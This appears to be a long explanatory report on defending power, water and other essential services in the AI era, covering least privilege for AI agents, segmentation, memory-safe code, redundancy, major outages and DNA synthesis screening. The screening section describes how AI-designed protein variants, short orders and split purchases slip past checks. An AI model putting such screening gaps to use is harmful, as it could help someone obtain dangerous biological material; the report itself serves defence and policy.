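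When no patch exists or the operator can't install one, the operator can protect the device from outside. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) lists measures such as separating the device from other networks and "virtual patching", in which other equipment blocks traffic that would exploit the flaw. Operators can often take these measures within the head start. But the flaw remains, and anyone who gets behind the protective equipment can still use it. Operators should therefore record each workaround with a date for replacing it, because temporary measures without one tend to become permanent.

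### Limiting what accounts and AI agents can reach

Once an attacker has a working password, the damage they can do depends on the account's permissions. With an account that can only read sensor data, they can leak the data but can't open a valve. The principle of least privilege therefore applies to people as well as AI agents. Each person and agent should have a separate account, with permissions that expire when the task ends.

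Many industrial sites fall short of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) describes a second SANS survey, of nearly 700 professionals. One of the two most common types of incident, at 31%, involved stolen credentials that worked on both office and plant systems. If an employee's email password also works in the control room, an attacker who obtains it by phishing can threaten the plant.

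AI agents make the problem worse because organisations often don't know what the agents can reach. In the SANS survey on AI threats, 37% of organisations were using or piloting AI to automate or control industrial processes. Of the systems in operation, 26% could send data or commands back to the controls, and respondents didn't know whether another 26% could. Such a system usually involves an AI platform, a cloud host and an equipment supplier. According to the survey report, none of them documents whether the combined system can send commands.

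Michael Hoffman's survey recommends treating an AI system's commands as cautiously as a human operator's. The control system should reject any value the equipment can't safely handle, limit how fast a value can change and flag anything unusual. A person should approve changes that affect safety. Suppose a water utility normally doses a chemical at 2 units and the equipment is safe up to 4. The controls would reject a command for 20 units and raise an alarm at a command for 3.5. Like the pump limit in the earlier example, these checks protect the plant only if the agent can't change them.

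Misuse of a valid account is hard to spot because the account has permission for each action. The usual signs are logins at odd hours, access to systems unrelated to the user's job, or sudden use of permissions not needed for months. Approval by telephone is another weak point, because site staff often approve after-hours access when they recognise the caller's voice. One in five respondents in the AI survey had encountered deepfakes aimed at these staff. Calling back on a number already on file would defeat most of these attempts.

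### Dividing networks so that a breach stays local

Segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only pre-approved connections between them. For example, office computers might receive readings from a water treatment works but be unable to send commands to it. An intruder who takes over an office computer would then have to get through another barrier to reach the pumps.

A few strong barriers can greatly reduce the success rate of an attack with many steps. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time, and every step is equally hard and independent of the others. The model then gets through each step about 98.4% of the time. If the defender strengthens three of the steps so that each stops half of the attempts that reach it, the completion rate falls to about 8%.

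If a single administrator's password opens all three barriers, they amount to one barrier, and the rate falls only to about 31%. This is the common-cause problem again, and a reason to use separate accounts on each side of a boundary. A real attacker can also retry after a failure, so segmentation works best when someone is watching for failed attempts.

Segmentation fails when a route exists that isn't on the list of permitted connections. An engineer may carry a laptop or USB drive from the office to the plant, or a supplier may install its own remote connection. In the AI survey, 24% of respondents named removable media as an entry point, up from 15%. An operator can look for such routes by comparing actual traffic with the list and by checking whether an ordinary office account can log in to plant equipment.

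Older sites may not be able to divide their networks quickly. In *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, a 2026 article on the website The IT Nerd, John Strand, who owns a security testing company, said that operators cannot isolate some old systems without serious disruption. A utility in that position could first close the connections that are safe to close and add extra monitoring to the others.

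### Replacing code that is prone to memory errors

Much of the world's basic software is written in C and C++, languages that let a program read or write outside the part of memory set aside for it. An attacker can sometimes use such an error to take control of the program. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Rust's compiler rejects code that might misuse memory before the program can run, and a running program stops if it tries to read past the end of a list.

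Google's experience with Android suggests that switching to memory-safe languages works even without rewriting old code. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24%, after its programmers began writing most new code in these languages. New code tends to contain the most undiscovered flaws, so changing its language has a large effect. But these percentages don't show whether the total number of flaws fell, and memory-safe languages don't prevent other mistakes, such as giving a user the wrong permissions.

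The US defence research agency DARPA runs a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), which aims to automate the translation of old C code to the standard of a skilled Rust programmer. C programs often rely on practices that Rust forbids. A translator can mark those parts "unsafe", but this switches off some of Rust's checks and so reduces the protection gained from translating. It can also restructure the program, at the risk of changing what the program does. Two signs of a poor translation are therefore a large amount of "unsafe" code and outputs that differ from those of the original program.

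This work will take longer than a head start of four to seven months. Even if the translation were perfect, equipment already in use would run the old code until the manufacturer released a new version and the operator installed it.

### What AI has done for defenders

In August 2025 DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched open-source software for flaws and wrote patches without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11 of those. The average cost was about $152 per task, far less than a human expert would charge.

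Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown flaws in software, has shown that AI can find them outside a contest. In July 2025 Google said the agent had found a flaw known only to attackers in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time to stop them from using it. The following month Google announced the agent's first batch of 20 flaws, mostly in open-source software. These are the company's own accounts, and the number of flaws found doesn't show how many computers became safer.

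Many of the flaws found can remain unfixed. In the DARPA final, 61% of the real flaws found got a patch. If organisations installed those patches at the 26% rate in Verizon's data, only about 16% of the flaws found would be fully fixed. This is only an illustration, since the two rates describe different software, but it shows why finding more flaws may bring little benefit while organisations are slow to install patches.

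Developers also offer selected defenders early or less restricted access to their strongest models, as OpenAI does through its Daybreak programme. The best measure of such a programme would be how many of the flaws its members find are fixed on systems in use before open-weight models can find them too.

Software flaws can be found faster than maintainers can patch them. CIS reports that a backlog of flaw reports forced the closure of programmes that pay people to report flaws. These included the programmes run by cURL, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of products, and by HackerOne, which collected reports on widely used open-source software. Small groups, often volunteers, maintain much of this software. They can deal with a report more quickly if it comes with a tested patch, so an AI company that searches such software for flaws should include a tested patch with each report.

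### Who can keep up

There is a good argument that defenders gain in the long run. A software company can test its code with the best available model before attackers can get the product. The company can also see the source code, which attackers often can't, and one patch can protect every user. If searches remove flaws faster than programmers add them, later searches should find fewer. Irregular's result with hardened targets fits this argument.

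The argument holds only if fixes reach the systems at risk. That is plausible for a web browser or cloud service that updates itself, but much less so for a 20-year-old pump controller whose manufacturer may no longer exist. The long-run gain and the short-run danger can both be real, because they apply to different equipment. During the transition, better tools for finding flaws may make old equipment less safe, since attackers can use them on systems that nobody will patch.

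*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published by the OT Cyber Coalition in November 2026, focuses on this older equipment. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from industry, government and security firms. Its 18 recommendations to the US government include stronger requirements for manufacturers, protection for equipment that operators can't patch, and money for operators with few resources. The coalition represents companies that sell security products for industrial systems, so its members would benefit from much of this spending. Strand agreed with the advice but said that operators had needed it 15 or 20 years ago, and that such reports rarely give them a realistic way to follow it.

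Estonia's doctrine is based on the assumption that a small country can't match its attackers' spending. Raieste and colleagues propose that a state first choose the few functions it cannot do without, and then harden the digital services on which trust in everything else depends, such as those that prove a person's identity. Every regulated organisation would have to meet a minimum standard, and a regulator could suspend an unsafe service or force it to switch to its fallback. They also want the law to authorise defenders in advance to act within hours, subject to later review. Raieste and colleagues come from the Estonian government, two banks, a university and Nortal, a software company that works for governments and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

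Choosing what to protect first is the doctrine's most useful idea for a small utility, which doesn't have the staff to do everything within the head start. In the first weeks it could take its controllers off the internet and replace default and shared passwords. Over the next few months it could restrict its AI agents to reading data and close unnecessary links between office and plant. A regional body could scan for exposed devices and test patches for many utilities, so that each didn't need its own specialist. Some old controllers would still be vulnerable at the end of the seven months, so the utility would need offline backups and staff who can run the plant by hand.

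## Keeping power, water and other essential services running

A utility's customers still need water when an attack or a faulty AI agent gets past its defences. Keeping essential services running takes five steps: deciding which services must not stop, tracing what each one depends on, providing a backup that doesn't share those dependencies, keeping people able to run the service by hand, and rehearsing the switch to backup or manual operation. Engineers developed most of these methods for storms, equipment faults and wars, so they have long experience of how the methods work and fail.

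### Deciding which services must not stop

No country can afford a full backup for everything. Raieste and colleagues would have governments first protect a "Minimum Viable State", the few functions whose loss would harm life, the financial system, public order or the workings of the state. They want the government to rehearse a fallback for each. Supplying drinking water clearly belongs on the list, unlike sending out water bills. Card payments are harder to place, because shops can manage without them for an hour, but after several days households with no cash can't buy food. Recording how long each service can be down before people come to harm helps with such cases.

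Lists of essential services tend to grow. The US government's list has 55 entries, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on protecting services that people's lives depend on.

Essential services are easier to keep running when each has a set minimum to deliver. PCAST (2024), the council that advises the US president on science and technology, recommended "minimum viable delivery objectives" for services that daily life depends on. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), in guidance written with American and other agencies, tells operators to identify their critical customers and set a target based on those customers' needs, such as megawatts of power or gallons of water a day. Operators can then work out the smallest set of systems that would meet the target.

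Suppose a utility supplies 60 million litres a day to 300,000 people from 12 treatment works of equal size. If 50 litres per person covers drinking, cooking and basic washing, households need 15 million litres, and hospitals and the fire service might need another 5 million. The utility then has to guarantee 20 million litres, which four of its 12 works could supply.

### Tracing what each service depends on

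A treatment works needs electricity and chemicals, but it may also need computer services that people don't usually think of as part of the plant. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists several that industrial systems often share with office networks, including the directory that checks passwords, the source of the correct time, data storage and backup software. If the plant's computers check passwords on an office server, disconnecting the office network to stop an attack could lock operators out of the plant's controls.

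Restarting a system can require things that keeping it running does not. POWER's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* gives the example of licensing servers, which confirm that a customer has paid for a program. A utility with a spare computer and a clean copy of its software might still be unable to start the program if it can't reach the supplier's licensing server.

For each system, an operator should therefore ask what it needs to run, what it needs to restart, and who else supplies those things. The operator should keep asking until it reaches something it controls or has a substitute for.

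AI services are particularly hard to trace because customers often don't know what the services run on. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* warns that suppliers that seem different may use the same model, cloud or orchestration layer (the software that passes work between models). If a utility buys one AI assistant for maintenance and another for scheduling, and both suppliers rent the same model, an outage of that model will stop both assistants. Such overlap is likely because, according to a report cited in SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, the AI sector is concentrated in a handful of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build their products.

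### Forms of redundancy

The simplest form of redundancy is spare capacity. Power grids follow the N-1 rule, which requires a system with N parts to keep working after losing any one of them. If three lines that can each carry 100 megawatts (MW) supply a city, the operator plans to send no more than 200 MW through them, so that any two could carry the whole load. After one line fails, the operator must adjust the system so that it could survive another loss. The rule offers much less protection when one cause disables several parts at once.

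A backup that uses a different technology or supplier can help when a single failure would disable both a system and its duplicate. In May 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the account that ran the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. UniSuper kept duplicates in two locations, but both belonged to that account, so the deletion removed both. Backups with another provider helped the fund restore service.

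Backups also need protection from whatever destroys the original, and keeping them offline provides it. When the NotPetya malware struck the shipping company Maersk in 2017, it wiped nearly all of the roughly 150 servers that held the company's user accounts and permissions. These servers constantly copied one another, and Maersk had no separate backup of them. One server in Ghana survived because a power cut happened to have disconnected it, and Maersk rebuilt its network from that copy.

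Manual operation lets people take over from computers. In December 2015 attackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The companies then ran parts of their networks by hand for months. They could do this because the substations still had switches that people could operate and the companies still employed people who knew how to operate them.

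Most power stations need electricity to run their own pumps, fans and controls, so a grid that has lost all power needs black-start stations, which can start without electricity from the grid. These are often hydroelectric plants, where water turns the turbine as soon as staff open the gates. Operators use black-start stations to power small areas called islands, and then join the islands together. Throughout this process, operators have to keep generation and demand in balance, or the new island loses power again.

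Some equipment takes so long to replace that a spare must be ready before the original fails. The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council reported in 2024 that large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity for transmission, took 80 to 210 weeks to arrive after an order. Manufacturers build many of them for a particular site, so a spare from one substation may not fit another. Utilities can share a stock of spares if they agree on standard designs, but they also need a way to move transformers that weigh hundreds of tonnes.

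### Two providers that share a weakness

A company that relies on an AI or cloud service could pay for a second provider. Suppose each provider is down for 8.76 hours a year, or 0.1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down 0.1% of 0.1% of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. If 10% of each provider's outages come from something they share, such as a network supplier, those shared outages take both down for 52.6 minutes a year. Independent outages that happen to coincide bring the total to about 53 minutes, 100 times as long as the first estimate. This is the beta-factor model from earlier, with β = 0.1.

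| Arrangement | Expected time without service each year |
|---|---|
| One provider | 8.76 hours |
| Two providers, nothing shared | 32 seconds |
| Two providers, 10% of outages shared | 53 minutes |
| Three providers, 10% of outages shared by all | 53 minutes |
| Two providers, 5% of outages shared | 27 minutes |
| Two providers, 10% shared, and a manual fallback that works nine times in ten | 5 minutes |

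An imperfect manual fallback that works without any of the providers is far more useful than a third provider with the same weakness as the first two.

These averages can mislead, because 53 minutes a year might mean one outage of almost nine hours every ten years. They also leave out the time it takes to switch providers. If the main provider has six outages a year and the company takes ten minutes to switch each time, it loses an hour a year to switching alone. Instructions written for one AI model also may not produce the same results with another, so the company has to test its work on the second model before an outage.

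The second provider must also have spare capacity. If two providers each use 70% of their capacity and serve similar numbers of customers, and one fails, the other could face demand of up to 140% of its capacity. A grid operator using the N-1 rule would keep capacity in reserve for such a failure, but no general rule requires AI companies to do so. A contract for reserved capacity would help the customers who can afford one.

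### Three large failures

The following failures show how one fault can spread through systems that many organisations share, and which backups worked. None of them involved a fault in an AI model.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. According to the company's root cause analysis, the new file required 21 inputs, but the program on the computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic check had approved the file. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

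CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive a correction, so staff had to start them one at a time in a special mode and delete the faulty file. After about ten days, 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online. Family doctors in England used paper records and handwritten prescriptions in the meantime. Delta Air Lines had more trouble recovering and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

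CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages. The same precaution would make sense for an AI company changing a model that thousands of businesses use. Because the model runs on the company's own servers, the company could probably reverse a bad change faster than CrowdStrike did, but it couldn't undo actions that agents had already taken.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was much faster. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, found several interacting causes. The voltage in Spain rose too high, and generators disconnected automatically to avoid damage. Many of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them pushed it higher and caused more generators to disconnect.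 The grid lost more than 2,500 MW of generation in about 78 seconds.

Continental Europe keeps reserves for the sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so the amount of generation lost was within what the system had planned for. But those reserves replace missing power and do not lower the voltage. The automatic defence against a shortage, which disconnects some customers to keep the rest supplied, could not stop the collapse either. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

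Spain had spare equipment for lowering the voltage, called shunt reactors. About 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and staff had to connect the rest by hand, which was too slow to prevent the blackout, although manual operation was useful for restarting the grid. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) adds that some generators cut out earlier than the rules allowed because their protection settings were wrong. Staff at a water utility would also be too slow if an AI agent issued harmful commands every second and the dosing pump had no limit of its own.

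The rest of Europe's grid separated safely from Spain and Portugal. Operators then restored power using hydroelectric plants and links to France and Morocco, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. Power Peak Digest reports that eight black-start islands, areas restarted without power from the wider grid, were working in Spain by 15:30, although some first attempts had failed. Portugal's transmission network was fully back at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 04:00.

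Spain's competition regulator, CNMC, later inspected nine hydroelectric stations and a distribution company. González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* that the regulator called the recovery "swift and effective", but found that nobody had comprehensively tested the process and that some stations in the plan were unavailable when operators needed them, so other plants filled the gap. CNMC asked the grid operator to make sure that the stations in the plan don't undergo scheduled maintenance at the same time.

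On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, disrupted websites and apps around the world. Users sent more than 17 million reports to Downdetector, a service that tracks outages. AWS traced the problem to the system that maintains the internet addresses of one of its databases in Virginia. Separate copies of a program did this work so that one could continue if another failed. One copy fell behind and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, leaving the database with no address.

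AWS staff had to correct this by hand. The database recovered in just under three hours, but the last of the main services that depended on it took about 14 hours. Customers with copies of their data in another region could still use them, although updates from Virginia were delayed. A conflict between the redundant programs caused the fault, similar to the risk Sagan described in adding aircraft engines. A business with both its main system and its backup in Virginia could have lost both.

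All three failures were obvious within minutes. But an AI system can keep running while it gives wrong answers, as the faulty dosing program did, so nobody has a reason to switch to the backup. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore recommends separate targets for restoring a service and for restoring confidence in its decisions. To meet the second target, an organisation needs records of which model and instructions produced each decision, because without them it may restart the system with the same fault.

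### When AI and infrastructure depend on each other

In *Load-Bearing*, a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that this dependence is increasingly mutual. Operators use AI to manage power grids, transport and communications, and AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A failure in one could therefore make the other harder to repair. For example, a storm might cut the phone lines to a utility that uses a remote AI service to plan its repair crews' work. The utility could not then reach the AI, even if the AI was still working.

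Backup generators weaken this argument somewhat, because large data centres can run for a time without the grid. The danger is greater in a long blackout, or if the connection to the data centre fails. A utility can reduce the danger by keeping on site a simple repair plan that doesn't require AI.

Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to gradually displace workers, leaving fewer opportunities for people to take over manually or reverse course. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. They recommend building in resilience now, before changes become too expensive to reverse.

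How fast this will happen is uncertain. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice that hospitals should stop training radiologists, which looked premature a decade later. RAND is concerned that such forecasts can cause worker shortages even when they are wrong, because students avoid a career they expect to vanish and employers stop paying for training. The human fallback could then disappear before the AI is reliable enough to do without it.

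### Keeping people able to run the service by hand

In 2020, many US government systems still used COBOL, an old programming language that few new programmers had learned. When 24 million workers lost their jobs early in the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. RAND uses the case as a warning about training, but the case also shows that a fallback can depend on people who aren't listed in any plan.

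People can lose skills while still in the job. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that may become cancerous. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

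Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. If the same is true of plant operators, they need to practise working out what is wrong when a reading looks odd, as well as turning valves, because diagnosis is the skill most likely to have faded.

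RAND proposes a reserve of critical workers, with paid training places, incentives for experienced staff to stay, written procedures, and regular drills and recertification. Written procedures alone would not be enough, because much of the knowledge in these jobs comes from doing them.

The number of people matters as much as their skill. Suppose that running one of the utility's 12 treatment works by hand takes one operator at all times, in two 12-hour shifts a day. Each works then needs 14 shifts a week. With 20 trained operators who each work four shifts a week, the utility can cover 80 shifts, enough for five works, which is one more than it needs for essential supply. If retirements leave fewer than 14 operators, it can no longer keep four works running for long, even if all the equipment is in order.

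### Rehearsing the switch

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched the CI Fortify programme on 5 May 2026 to get operators through these steps before a crisis. CISA asks them to assume that attackers are already inside their operational technology and that phone, internet and outside suppliers are unreliable. The programme's two aims are isolation and recovery. Isolation means cutting plant systems off from other networks while continuing to deliver essential services, for "weeks to months" if necessary. Recovery covers backups, replacing damaged systems and switching to manual operation if isolation fails. CI Fortify is not binding, but *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, expects it to influence regulators, insurers and courts after an incident.

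Operators can cut connections in stages. The joint guidance describes a fictional electricity company that first stops remote workers from reaching its plant systems, then blocks remote access from its own offices. If the threat grows, it disconnects the office network entirely, then cuts the less important links between plants, and finally isolates its vital systems. The company decides in advance what will trigger each step and keeps a paper copy of the plan.

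Isolation also creates problems. The plant stops receiving security patches, outside specialists can't see what is happening, and staff may carry in malware on USB drives. Isolation also doesn't remove an intruder or a corrupted program already inside the plant. And because the plant loses access to cloud services when the connection closes, following the security plan could cut a utility off from an AI service it relies on. An isolation drill is therefore a good test of whether the utility can manage without its AI.

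The test has to include the whole system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that isolating one vital system at a time may not reveal every dependency, since each can still rely on the others. In MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*, CISA engineer Matthew Rogers makes the same point about small tests, but suggests that beginners start with something modest, such as checking whether staff can communicate without their usual phones and email. In September 2026 CISA was still assessing operators' abilities and preparing its recovery advice, so it is too early to say whether the programme works.

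A full test can interrupt the service, which is one reason operators put it off. Black-start stations are easier to test on their own, and Digital Substation reports a recommendation, made after the Iberian blackout, to test them every three years and after significant changes to their control or protection systems. A water utility would be safer running a full test on a quiet night with full reservoirs than on a hot afternoon.

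### The cost of idle capacity

The main objection to these measures is their expense. RAND concedes that redundancy is "inherently inefficient", and that backup workers, like backup generators, look unproductive until something fails. A competitor without backups can charge less. A company also pays the full cost of its backups, while its customers suffer much of the loss from an outage, so it may sensibly buy less protection than the public needs. RAND concludes that governments have to coordinate the work.

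Sharing makes spare capacity cheaper. With three equal power lines, the N-1 rule leaves a third of the capacity unused, but with ten it leaves only a tenth. Ten water utilities could similarly share two emergency crews. This works if the utilities fail at different times, but if they all use the same AI provider, an outage could leave all ten needing the two crews at once. The joint guidance predicts competition for specialists, fuel and chemicals in a crisis. A utility should therefore share backups with others that have different suppliers, and keep its own staff for failures that would affect everyone.

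Using the backup regularly also makes it less wasteful. If the utility ran each of its four essential works by hand for one day a month, it would need eight extra shifts a month, or about 96 hours of work. That is a little more than half of one full-time job, and each of the 20 operators would practise about five times a year.

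## Screening and surveillance against engineered pandemics

Running a water works by hand takes healthy operators, and a pandemic could make many of them ill at once. Two layers of defence act before an engineered pandemic spreads that widely. Synthesis screening means checking orders for custom-made DNA, and the people who place them, which makes dangerous material harder to obtain. Surveillance means looking for early signs of an outbreak, so that people can respond while it is small.

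Screening and surveillance predate advanced AI, but they matter more now that developers treat recent models as possibly able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies called this a precaution, because they could not rule out that the models would give such help.

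### How much AI helps beginners

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the process of building a virus. They assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. Neither group received instruction in the work.

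Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). These were too few successes to determine whether AI helped. The margin of error runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range still included no benefit. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

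Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, whereas many readers had taken the result to mean that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. In one task, 56 people with AI had apparently asked for the right materials but only 12 finished, a success rate of 21%. The notebooks showed that only 29 had actually used the right materials and method, which puts the success rate at the bench as high as 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes found in the conversations, but a beginner using one might still fail, since some of the participants who used the wrong materials or method might have failed at the bench anyway.

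AI helps beginners much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and exercises. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small test of whether novices planned better with Beam than with the open-weight model Kimi K3. The test involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Reflection said in November that its laboratory trials were at an early stage. For now, governments have to decide how much to spend on screening without knowing how much current models help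 novices.

### From order to delivery

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA usually sends the sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes the checks from an industry insider's point of view. The supplier checks who the customer is, then uses software to compare the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, called a sequence of concern, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

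Suppose a university vaccine laboratory orders a gene from a dangerous virus. Screening software flags the order, and a specialist at the supplier confirms that the laboratory exists, does this kind of research and is expecting the delivery. The supplier can then ship it. If the same order came from a company registered last month at a private address, the specialist would ask for more evidence, and would refuse and report the order if the company provided none.

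As with AI monitors, most screening alarms are false. If a supplier receives 200,000 orders a year, two of them malicious, and the software flags 1% of the harmless ones, specialists have about 2,000 orders to investigate, which takes about 1,000 hours a year at half an hour each. Gammack adds that screening delays some orders and loses others, so a supplier that skips it can win business from one that doesn't.

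### How much the software misses

Comparing a DNA order with known threats works less well when the sequence is new. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and other organisations tested four screening tools. They used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 hazardous proteins on a computer and checked which the tools flagged. The worst tool missed more than three-quarters of them. The researchers told the developers before publishing, and the developers updated their software. On average, the updated tools missed about 28% of all variants, but only about 3% of those judged most likely to work.

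The 3% figure is more relevant, because a variant that has lost its harmful function is not a threat. But the researchers predicted which variants would keep that function without making them, so nobody knows the miss rate for variants that are actually dangerous.

Even good screening software only helps if suppliers use it. In an earlier FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) placed disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA, a miss rate of 95% for the system as a whole.

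Suppliers that use the same screening software have the same gaps, but one fix to the software protects them all, as long as someone tests for gaps before an attacker finds them.

### Who has to screen

The United States first issued guidance on screening in 2010, as voluntary good practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how the government made it a condition of research funding, then withdrew that policy in 2025. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more letters with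 approved software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for up to five years.

| Place | Position | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| United States, proposed | Bills in both chambers of Congress | Suppliers, whoever their customers are |
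| European Union | Screening rules in biotechnology legislation that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 | Nobody until the European Parliament and member governments adopt them |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since the guidance is voluntary |

The American policy leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. The Senate bill would have the Department of Commerce require suppliers directly to screen, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Many suppliers support a legal duty because it would stop competitors from undercutting them. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic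 Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed an open letter calling for one. Their companies would benefit too, because screening reduces the danger from their models while suppliers pay for it.

Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to the American market. The rules would not have this effect on suppliers that can do without American customers.

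Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, are harder to control because no supplier sees the order. Under the new policy, these machines must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the rule applies only to new machines and that the many already in use can still be misused, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report based on *Science*'s coverage. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it.

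Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but pointed out that it leaves orders under 50 letters unchecked, and that a customer can split purchases between several suppliers. Detecting split purchases would require suppliers to share information about orders, which raises commercial secrecy problems. The policy also relies on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and send suppliers test orders, but only as far as NIST's funding allows.

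Screening would leave gaps even if it met ambitious targets. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies only to suppliers that screen, as few as 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order, and up to 28% would miss it. An attacker who knew which suppliers would miss it would use one of them, but an attacker who had to guess would probably meet a working check first and risk a report to the police. Sentinel Bio therefore also aims to keep it hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

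### Noticing an outbreak

If someone obtains and releases a pathogen anyway, the next layer is surveillance. It doesn't depend on how the pathogen was made, so it also covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents.

| Method | What it can notice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from clinics and hospitals | Unusual illness, or a cluster of similar cases | Starts only when people feel ill enough to seek care |
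| Wastewater tests for chosen pathogens | A known pathogen in a whole community, including people without symptoms | Finds only what the laboratory chose to test for |
| Metagenomic sequencing of patients' samples | An unexpected or new pathogen in a person who is ill | Expensive, and a doctor has to order it |
| Metagenomic sequencing of wastewater | An unexpected or new pathogen in a whole community | The pathogen makes up a tiny share of the genetic material |

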